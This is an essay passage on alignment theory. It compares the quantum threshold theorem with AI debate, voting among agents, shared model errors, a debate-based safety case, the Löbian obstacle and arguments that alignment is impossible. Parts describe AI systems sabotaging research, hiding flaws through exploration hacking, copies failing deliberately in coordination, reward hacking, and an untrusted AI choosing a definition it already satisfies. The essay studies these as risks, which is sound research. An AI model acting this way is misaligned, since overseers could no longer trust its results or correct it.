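5. The correcting parts may also fail. Aharonov and Ben-Or's circuits correct errors with gates that are as noisy as the rest. Knill and colleagues are less strict, and assume that the ordinary computer which processes measurements makes no mistakes.
6. The construction is explicit. The proof describes how to turn any circuit into a reliable one.

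### Voting among agents

Redundancy might make AI systems more reliable, as it can for quantum computers. But amplification, in which a person combines the work of several assistants, can make a system more capable but less reliable. If each of ten assistants independently has a 1% chance of acting against the person's wishes, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three agents discuss what to do, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. The group then takes one of the actions with the most approval.

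In the simplest case, each question has one right answer and the agents make mistakes independently. If each agent has an error rate of p, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so an error rate of 0.1 falls to 0.028. The gain is larger when p is small. A task of 10,000 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having no errors. If three agents vote on every step, the chance rises to about 97%.

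Since voting roughly squares the error rate, it can produce a threshold. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the error rate by ten, and a vote among three follows. An error rate that starts at 0.1% rises to 1%, falls to 0.03% after the vote, and is about 0.003% after the second round. One that starts at 1% rises to 10%, falls to 2.8%, and is 19% after the second round. The threshold is a starting error rate of about 1 in 300. Christiano argues more generally that if amplification raises the error rate by a constant factor and voting lowers it by more than a constant factor, people can increase both capability and reliability, provided the initial error rate is low enough.

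Christiano did not prove that real agents meet these conditions, and described several ways in which they might not:

- A question may have many good answers. If each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents cannot recognise one another's good answers, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%.
- A task may need a long plan. Choosing one agent's first step can commit the group to that agent, because the others do not know how to continue its plan.
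- One agent may be much more capable than the others. If it is untrustworthy, it can steer the group towards failures too subtle for them to notice.

The agents must also fail on different questions. If they always fail on the same 10% of questions, voting changes nothing. On questions that most agents get wrong, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60% to 65%.

### A million steps without an error

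*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models of the time, working alone, began to fail at around six disks, which take 63 moves.

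Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all wrong answers are the same, and the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where p is the chance that a single call is right and k is the required lead. If a single call is wrong about once in 1,000 times, a lead of three reduces this to about once in a billion. The chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is then about 99.9%. A lead of two would give only about 35%.

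The system made every move correctly. For s steps, the expected number of calls grows as s ln s, so the overhead is as small as in the threshold theorem.

The errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. If every move were equally difficult, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of the shared errors.

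This experiment comes close to meeting the six criteria, but its task is very different from alignment. The prompt supplied a strategy that determines the correct move in every position, so votes were easy to compare. The setup gave the model no reason to choose a wrong move on purpose. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they tested only the ability to carry out a plan at this scale. They also report promising early results on multiplying long numbers, using a system that splits up the task as well as carrying out the steps.

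### Mistakes that models share

Using different models instead of copies of one model might make errors more independent. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept it 3.7% of the time (0.1² + 0.3 × 0.09).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared error in 15 open-weight models from five families. It used two methods to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second method, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The paper also cites Kohli (2026),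 who found that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated link. Reward models, which score answers during training, can also fail together. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives an example in which every reward model in a group gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the request.

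Whether reliability amplification reduces errors depends on how many of them the agents share. Suppose again that each round multiplies the error rate by ten, and that voting removes every error except those all the agents share. If they share 5% of their errors, each round halves the error rate, so ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. If they share 30%, the error rate triples each round. Adding voters does not help in either case. Christiano also thought voting was more likely to reduce errors by a constant factor than to square the error rate.

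The threshold theorem allows correlations that weaken with distance, but moving AI models farther apart does not make them more independent. Two copies of a model are as similar in different countries as they are in the same building.

It is also hard to measure how many errors models share. Gorbett and colleagues cite a proof by Afrin and Shihab (2026) that scores alone cannot reveal an error all the judges share. Their own method detects some shared errors without using the right answers. They ask two models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

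### How the alignment theorems score

None of the debate, single-prover or corrigibility theorems meets all six criteria. The table covers prover-estimator debate, Guan and colleagues' method of checking a single prover by resetting it, and Nayebi's agent that ranks obedience above its task.

| Criterion | Prover-estimator debate | Single prover with resets | Nayebi's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success has a definition in advance | Yes: the answer that a complete check using human judgment would give | Yes: the output of a known computation | Yes: for example, waiting for approval and telling the truth |
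| Measurable assumption about components | Partly: an argument's structure determines its stability, but nobody knows how often stable arguments exist | Partly: developers can estimate robustness for some tasks, but must also trust the reset | No: the learned utility must be accurate in every possible situation |
| Reliability at any scale | No: deeper debates tolerate fewer unsuitable questions | Yes, if the computation stays equally robust | No: the error bound grows more than ninefold each round |
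| Modest overhead | Partly: few human judgments, but a very high limit on the estimator's computation | Mostly: in the largest test, the prover took 59 times as long as direct computation | Unknown: the theorem starts with a trained agent |
| Correcting parts may fail | Partly: play can be slightly imperfect, but human judgment counts as correct | Partly: some human errors do no harm, but the reset must work | Partly: small learning errors are acceptable, but nothing corrects them |
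| Explicit construction | Partly: the rules are explicit, but training must find the strategies | Yes: Guan and colleagues ran it | Partly: the utilities are explicit, but not a way to make an agent pursue them |

Prover-estimator debate scales poorly because the prover must have stable arguments, and know the answers to their parts, for almost every question. In the earlier example with a stability parameter of 3, at most one question in 73,000 can be an exception with five levels, and at most one in 18 million with ten. If each claim has nine parts, the permitted share of exceptions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of basic claims. Shor's scheme had a milder form of this problem, because the error rate it tolerated was inversely proportional to only a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

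The 2018 debate theorem does not match the quantum threshold theorem on overhead because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate does better on scale, but the prover must write out the entire argument.

There is also an explicit reward for training Thornley's neutral agents, which give up nothing to change their chances of being shut down. Trainers can measure neutrality during training, but the theorem does not guarantee that neutrality carries over to new situations. It also provides no way to make a partly neutral agent fully neutral.

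Guan and colleagues' single-prover method comes closest to matching the threshold theorem, but it covers far fewer cases. The theorem applies to every quantum circuit, while the method works only if the computation is robust and somebody has already described it.

### What supports the comparison

Robustness plays much the same role in these results as the noise rate does in the threshold theorem. It is a weaker requirement than the theorem's noise model in one respect, because the errors don't have to be independent. A liar can choose which answers to falsify, and the output is still correct if few enough answers are false.

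Prover-estimator debate may also let developers use the prover's average reward to check whether training has succeeded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this reward should fall below a known level if the prover cannot find stable arguments whose parts it can answer. However, a prover can also earn a high reward by exploiting a weak estimator, as sometimes happened in Guan and Hou's experiment, so the reward is informative only if the estimator plays well.

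The history of quantum computing suggests that impractical numbers in an early theorem are not a strong objection to it. Aharonov and Ben-Or calculated a threshold of about 10⁻⁶ in the best case. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* cites later proofs that raised it to at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and then 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. IBM Quantum gives estimates of 0.1% to 1% for newer codes. Better proofs might also lower the very large limit on the estimator's computing power in prover-estimator debate.

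Researchers also removed the problem in Shor's scheme quickly. By August 1996, three months after Shor's paper, Knill and Laflamme had a threshold for storing quantum information, and Aharonov and Ben-Or published a first version of their result for computation in 1997. Debate's dependence on depth might have a similar solution, but Li and colleagues have proved that some need for stability is unavoidable for methods that split claims into parts and treat human judgment as an oracle.

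### Where the comparison breaks down

A quantum computer is useful if its output is right, but an AI system that gives a correct answer may still have harmful aims, and verifying the answer reveals nothing about them. This matters less if people check everything the system does, and more if it can act unchecked or choose among several correct answers to suit its own purposes.

Another difference is that engineers build a fault-tolerant circuit from a design, whereas developers have to hope that training produces the strategies in a debate theorem. Resolution, an alignment research organisation founded in 2026, uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution adds that debate is useless if its equilibria are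 safe but practical training cannot reach them.

Human errors also differ from the errors that the threshold theorem covers. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* notes that the proved thresholds also hold for "adversarial" noise, in which errors may do the worst possible damage but chance still limits where they occur. A dishonest debater can choose a step that the judge gets wrong, so a judge who is wrong about only 0.1% of steps could be wrong in every debate.

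Redundancy doesn't correct judges' errors if the judges share a misconception. It may not correct the errors of AI judges either, since a model that deliberately fails at a particular step can do so in every copy. The copies don't need to communicate, because each can recognise the situation on its own.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what else developers would need before they could rely on debate. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people plan to use it. Theirs concerns a hypothetical system that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, then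 sends back a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The argument has four main claims, and each has gaps:

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium | A proof that practical training can find it, and evidence that the debaters are not avoiding good strategies |
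| Near this equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | Evidence that arguments are stable, that step-by-step arguments can establish the relevant truths, and that people's systematic errors are small |
| The error rate stays low during use | Evidence that developers can retrain the system often enough to keep up with new situations |
| So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A reliable estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and assurance that separate runs cannot coordinate |

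The gap in the first claim is known as exploration hacking. Training can reinforce a strategy only if the model tries it. To keep people from learning about a certain flaw, a debater might never mention it, so training would never reward it for mentioning the flaw. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to guarantee that this isn't happening. Among other things, they suggest training the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the prover was already playing well.

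For the second claim, they leave the evidence of stability blank. They expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. They also note that prover-estimator debate might miss an argument that changes the meaning of a word from one part to another, because the judge sees only one part.

The fourth claim depends on simple arithmetic. If the system takes 1,000 actions in one run and at most 1% are bad, it takes at most 10 bad actions on average. The company is safe only if sabotage would take many more than 10. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, because nobody knows which errors the judges would miss.

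The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a flaw, three debates would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But more debates would not help if they missed the flaw because of a common human bias.

Even a complete version of this safety case would therefore prove less than the threshold theorem does. It would show that the error rate stays below some limit in a setting where a few errors are tolerable, but not how to make the rate arbitrarily low. The third and fourth claims fail if a single mistake could be disastrous, which Buhl and colleagues think is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They describe the argument as "not strong with current techniques", but hope further research will strengthen it.

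*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after it is developed. Safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The quantum threshold helps at the design stage by giving hardware designers an error rate to aim for. The debate safety case identifies the evidence that developers lack but does not yet give them a comparable target. For example, Buhl and colleagues do not know what level of systematic human error would be low enough.

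### No proof yet in a toy setting

Geoffrey Irving helped write the 2018 debate paper, several of the later protocols and the safety case. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving suggested modelling a future AI system as a "basket of superintelligent heuristics" and asked whether anyone could prove, even in this toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. Irving's answer was "currently you absolutely cannot do that".

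This doesn't contradict the debate theorems, which assume that an honest debater has a suitable argument for the right answer. A heuristic can give the right answer without providing such an argument. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise an illness at a glance but be unable to justify the diagnosis step by step. Irving also considers obfuscated arguments an unsolved problem, because a system may be better at finding evidence for a false claim than against it.

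Irving says current experiments cannot fill this gap because models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours. Resolution, which Irving co-founded, plans to prove theorems that make assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks.

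## Why positive results are rare

The threshold theorem showed that quantum computers can work reliably with noisy components if the error rate is low enough. Alignment theory has no comparable result yet. All positive results about alignment may be hard to prove, or only those that matter in practice.

### Counting the theorems

*Impossibility Results in AI* lists 44 impossibility results relevant to AI. It marks 31 as proved, five as having proofs that fall short of full rigour, and eight as at least partly unproved.

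The list makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Many entries, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Arrow's theorem, come from logic, physics or economics rather than from alignment research. Others rest on premises that real tasks violate. For example, under a "no free lunch" theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, but only if every possible problem is equally likely, in which case past observations would not help predict future ones.

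Researchers have also proved many positive results, but they have not produced a feasibility proof. For example, Q-learning does not teach a robot to avoid interruptions, a neutral agent will not sacrifice anything to stay switched on, and a judge can settle a dispute about a million-step computation by checking one step.

### Trusting a successor

Research on one problem produced a negative result, then a positive one that nobody can use. Suppose an AI system is going to replace itself with an improved version, and both versions act only when they can prove that an action is safe. The original system cannot check each of its successor's future actions in advance, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, and found that the most straightforward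 design runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

The name comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. Let P be "the bridge is safe", and suppose the system can prove that the bridge is safe if there is a proof that it is. Now take the statement L, "if L is provable, the bridge is safe":

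1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove L, and can also prove that L is provable.
2. Together these give a proof that the bridge is safe.
3. The system trusts such proofs, so the bridge is safe. This shows that if L is provable, the bridge is safe.
4. But that is exactly what L states, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and it follows that the bridge is safe.

If a proof system could prove, for every statement, that a proof of that statement in the system guarantees its truth, it could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent therefore cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system as its own.

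An agent can trust a successor with a weaker system, but that successor's own successor must be weaker still. If an agent starts with 100 levels of strength and each generation loses one, the line ends after 100 generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of endless lines of agents that never fall below a chosen level of strength. It also proposes another way around the obstacle, based on whether a statement is assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that remain consistent.

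### Replacing proof with probability

An agent might instead be highly confident in its successor without a proof. But ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If a statement follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. That includes every true claim about the digits of π, even one that would take years to check.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) removes this requirement by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

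Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. About a tenth of these claims are true, so a trader who sells one share in each earns an average of 10 cents per share, and the total profit grows without limit. The reasoner must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents, unless it finds a quicker way to predict the digits. If it repeatedly prices pairs of incompatible claims at 60 cents each, a trader can sell both claims in a pair for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The reasoner therefore has to learn that the two claims exclude each other, even before it can work out which is true.

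Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. They prove that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, that it learns many patterns long before it can prove them, and that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Löb's theorem does not rule out this self-trust, because the algorithm assigns high probability to its future judgments without proving them true.

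The paper also calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only eventually, and the known bounds on how long that takes are weak, so running it for a year would not show that it had become trustworthy.

Trusting one's own future beliefs is also not the same as trusting a successor that acts. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove a positive result. Their paper, *Understanding Trust*, sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility. It thus took twelve years to get from the obstacle to basic theorems about idealised agents.

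### One bad case against a full description

A simple explanation is that negative results are easier to prove. A theorist can show that a checker for all programs fails by finding one program it gets wrong, but proving that a system is safe requires describing the system, every situation it might meet and what counts as safe. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour does not determine values takes one line, whereas Nayebi's proof that an agent defers to people requires five utilities, a set of weights and a model of the person.

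But impossibility can also be harder to prove than possibility. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the observation that proving impossibility often requires developing a new theory. It also quotes Yudkowsky's reply that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single working design would refute.

One bad situation is enough to refute the claim that a system is safe, just as one safe system is enough to refute the claim that no safe system exists. Yampolskiy accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is a safe system, because people can check the whole program and confirm that it is safe. One counterexample can refute a general claim, which explains why there are so many theorems against general methods. It does not explain why nobody has proved a guarantee for one useful system that its designers were free to choose.

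### No agreed definition

Designers cannot prove that a system is aligned without a definition of "aligned". Yampolskiy collects more than 30 definitions of the control problem and related terms, ranging from "AI doing the right thing" to formal conditions. Under one of these conditions, from Worley, an AI is aligned with a person if it likes option y at least as much as option x whenever the person does.

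That definition is precise, but a machine that values everything equally satisfies it. Such a machine always ranks y at least as high as x, so it counts as perfectly aligned with everyone, even though it has no reason to do anything useful. *Impossibility Results in AI* defines alignment quite differently, as a property of a group whose members all do at least as well by working together as any of them would by acting selfishly.

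Großmann divides the difficulty into deciding whose values should count, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their values change. Definitions based on outcomes can also make a system misaligned after the fact, although nothing about it has changed. Suppose an AI system had done what its users wanted by inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, such a definition would count the system as misaligned. Großmann therefore thinks the target must be fixed in advance. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann considers this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but someone still has to define a fair process.

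A positive theorem about alignment requires choosing one property to define it, whereas negative results often hold without an agreed definition. Rice's theorem, for example, covers nearly every property of a program's behaviour, so it applies to alignment under almost any definition.

Theorists can avoid the dispute over human values by choosing a narrower property, such as shutting down on request or reporting what a complete human check would find. They have defined these properties and proved positive results about them, so that dispute cannot be the main reason those results fall short of feasibility proofs.

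### No theory of what training produces

Most of the positive theorems do not cover what happens once training begins. *Resolution* suggests that some alignment problems would be trivial with a very complete theory of deep learning, because developers could determine from the training data and method which outcomes to rule out.

At present, researchers are often surprised by how training in one area affects a model's behaviour in others. Irving told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided such statements in its answers but wrote racist poems. Irving also described experiments in which developers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators. Good behaviour learned in one area can also spread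 to others. Researchers have no theory that predicts when good or bad behaviour will spread.

But a guarantee doesn't always need such a theory. Guan and colleagues' method of checking a single AI system works whatever the system has learned, as long as the reset works and the computation is robust. Irving similarly points out that engineers can have a theory of steel beams without a theory of atoms. A theory of alignment might likewise treat an AI as a fast reasoner with many rules of thumb and ignore the details of its network.

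The missing theory matters most for claims about what a system will do when nobody checks it. Without it, developers also cannot prove that training will produce the honest debaters or neutral agents that other theorems describe.

### Adversaria and Basinland

Positive results may also be rare because the usual methods of proof are too strict. *Impossibility Results in AI* describes safety as a search for worst-case guarantees, modelled as a game against an ideal adversary. A system that is reliable in all but one situation fails this test, even if that situation never arises.

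Whether the test is appropriate depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In an October 2025 talk, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two extreme possibilities. He modeled them on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds we might live in, depending on which conjectures about computation are true.

"Adversaria" treats alignment as a security problem. Training produces systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time is dangerous because the system will look for the 0.1% of cases where it fails, and people will feel safer than they are.

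In "Basinland", training has many basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that lead toward the same outcome. A system that starts close enough to good behaviour moves closer as training continues. Suppose each model helps train the next, and the share of bad judgments halves in the next model if it is below 20% and doubles if it is above. A first model with 10% bad judgments leads to one with about 0.01% after ten generations, while a first model with 25% leads to 50% and then 100%. Developers then need to start in the right region, which is a much weaker requirement than closing every gap, and several partial solutions can add up to one that works.

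If the world resembles Basinland, theorists may have few positive results because they have been trying to prove more than anyone needs. There is some evidence for Adversaria, though. Irving points out that a Go program trained against only one weak opponent learns habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. AI companies have also tried hard to stop reward hacking, but their released models still do it.

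A proof for Basinland might not be easier. It would have to show where the edge of the good basin lies and that training starts inside it, which again requires a theory of training. Irving says that nobody knows which world we are in, that the answer may depend on how people train and use AI, and that we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

### How few people have tried

Little alignment research has been done so far. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* estimates the total at a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. It argues that a few ideas might change the field, as they did in cryptography. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of experience that experiments work.

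Resolution is an attempt to change this. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus founded it in 2026, originally as Sequent. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Irving leads Resolution with Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if its early work succeeds.

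It plans to pursue several lines of research at once, including debate, learning theory and the study of model personalities. Any of them could fail, but the founders hope that one or two successes would be enough. They also want partial results to fill one another's gaps. For instance, learning theory might show when in training to intervene, and debate might show which behaviour to reward at that point. The founders hope to find obstacles too, and want to stay independent of AI companies partly so that they can publicise bad news.

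Neglect explains why there are few theorems, but not why so many of them are negative, since the same small group of people produced both kinds. It would explain the high share of negative results only if positive results also take longer than negative ones. The history of the Löbian obstacle suggests that they can, although one case is weak evidence.

### The case that alignment is impossible

A more direct explanation is that researchers cannot find a guarantee because there isn't one. Yampolskiy argues this by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" The car could respond in four ways:

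- **Explicit control:** it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** it pulls over at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control:** it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise.

Each step down the list requires the car to understand more and gives the passenger less control. People can give harmful orders if they have full control, and they have no control if the machine has all of it. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

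The example shows a trade-off, but a car that pulls over safely when told to would satisfy most passengers. The conclusion depends on requiring perfection, which Yampolskiy defends by arguing that partial safety is not enough when a failure could end humanity. Yet *Impossibility Results in AI*, which Yampolskiy coauthored a year later, marks the uncontrollability of AI as proved without full rigor and only "under degenerate conditions".

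Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof that the global control problem has no solution. Someone could copy any AI program that has been proved safe and remove its safety features. This shows that proving one program safe does not stop people from making an unsafe one, but it does not show that a safe AI is impossible.

Another argument holds that an AI stays aligned only if it keeps detecting and correcting its own errors, but that no machine can track all the physical effects its hardware has on the world. Small errors might accumulate over centuries, and the parts of the machines that happen to promote their own survival would spread, until the machines had made the planet unfit for people. Defenders of alignment reply that a capable, aligned system would foresee this and prevent it. Critics answer that this reply assumes the system can control such effects, which is the point in dispute.

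Incomplete control can be sufficient, as it is for a thermostat that ignores individual air molecules. Repeated risks also don't have to add up to certain failure. If an AI has a 1% chance of going wrong in its first round of self-modification and each later round is half as risky as the one before, the chance that it ever goes wrong is below 2%. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, takes account of this when he describes what an impossibility proof would need. One version would have to show that no AI can modify itself over many rounds while keeping the total chance of failure low, and nobody has proved that.

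Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. Nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable even in principle, and computer scientists usually rule out impossibility before investing heavily in a problem. Paul Christiano, also quoted in the paper, thinks the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. In Christiano's experience, clean algorithmic problems usually yield a solution or an impossibility proof within about ten years, and it is hard to tell from early failures which it will be. Christiano adds that an impossibility proof would also be useful, because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

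### Fields where the negative result came first

In several other fields, an early impossibility theorem showed researchers what to change. In 1983, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson presented their impossibility theorem about agreement between computers. The same year, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which computers toss coins when their votes do not settle the matter. If three computers toss, all three coins match a quarter of the time, so the chance of no match in 20 rounds is about 0.3%. An endless run is still possible, as the theorem requires, but its probability is zero.

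Privacy researchers had to weaken their goal before they could achieve it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database of statistics should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can do this. If an attacker knows that Ann is 5 centimetres shorter than the average woman in her country, publishing the average reveals her height, even if she is not in the data. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker guarantee called differential privacy, under which adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 10.5% when ε is 0.1. To publish a count with ε at 0.1, a statistician can add random noise with an average size of 10, which hardly matters in a survey of 100,000 people. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy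 for its 2020 census.

Program obfuscation took longer. It means scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing else from the code. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues constructed programs for which this is impossible. Roughly, each program outputs a secret when given a working copy of itself as input, and anyone holding the scrambled code has such a copy. They also suggested a weaker goal, which is to make the scrambled versions of two programs indistinguishable if the originals are equally long and do the same thing. Researchers proposed the first general method for this in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based one on well-studied assumptions. It is still much too slow for ordinary use.

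Alignment theorists have also settled for weaker goals. Thornley gave up complete preferences, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited debate to stable arguments, and Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability. But in alignment it is harder to tell whether the weaker goal is still good enough. A person can see what differential privacy protects and choose ε accordingly. Thornley's neutral agent allows people to shut it down, yet in one example it steals $2 when honest work would have earned its user far more.

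### Limits as design rules

Guo generalises from such cases and claims that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. To use a limit as a design rule, engineers must be able to compute it, know how much performance they lose by crossing it, and have a specific alternative. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is the classic case. Engineers can calculate a channel's maximum rate, faster transmission causes errors of a known size, and suitable codes work at any lower rate.

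Guo's main example is the number of reasoning steps after which a language model's accuracy collapses. For a network with L layers and width d, the estimate is 2.74 × ln L × √(ln d), or about 27 steps with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Guo recommends ordinary step-by-step reasoning up to that depth, repeated checks from there to twice that depth, and an external tool for longer tasks.

The rule depends on measurement as well as proof. Guo's theorem gives the general form of an upper limit, but the figure of 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to tests of twelve models, so a differently designed model might need a new figure.

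Few alignment theorems meet Guo's conditions. Li and colleagues' stability requirement for debate comes close, because a debater can calculate whether a claim meets it and how many debates it would take to catch a lie. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has no boundary to compute, because it applies equally to every policy. Thornley's theorems depend on an agent's preferences, which engineers cannot determine from its design. The theorems can help engineers choose which premise to drop, but they do not provide a number to design around.

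### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, a shortage of skilled mathematicians limited how fast any of this could change. AI can now do some of the mathematical work. Resolution gives the example that AI models recently disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

This weakens the explanations based on effort, because if AI can settle a question that had been open since 1946, a small field no longer has to wait for enough people to attempt each proof. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check proofs. Resolution plans to spend much of its budget on automating theory.

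Erdős's conjecture was stated precisely, however, and few alignment problems are. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems are worth proving. An AI could easily produce a correct, computer-checked proof that a machine indifferent to everything is aligned in Worley's sense, even though such a machine would be useless.

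AI can help with definitions indirectly by finding their unwanted consequences. Three researchers found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate, and their finding led to a new definition of stability. An AI that searched for such errors could test many candidate definitions in the time people now take to test one. This would probably produce more negative results at first, because researchers would discover which definitions fail.

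People would still have to judge whether a surviving definition described what they wanted. If they left that judgment to an AI they did not yet trust, it could pick a definition it already met. A proof checker would not detect this, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the definition.
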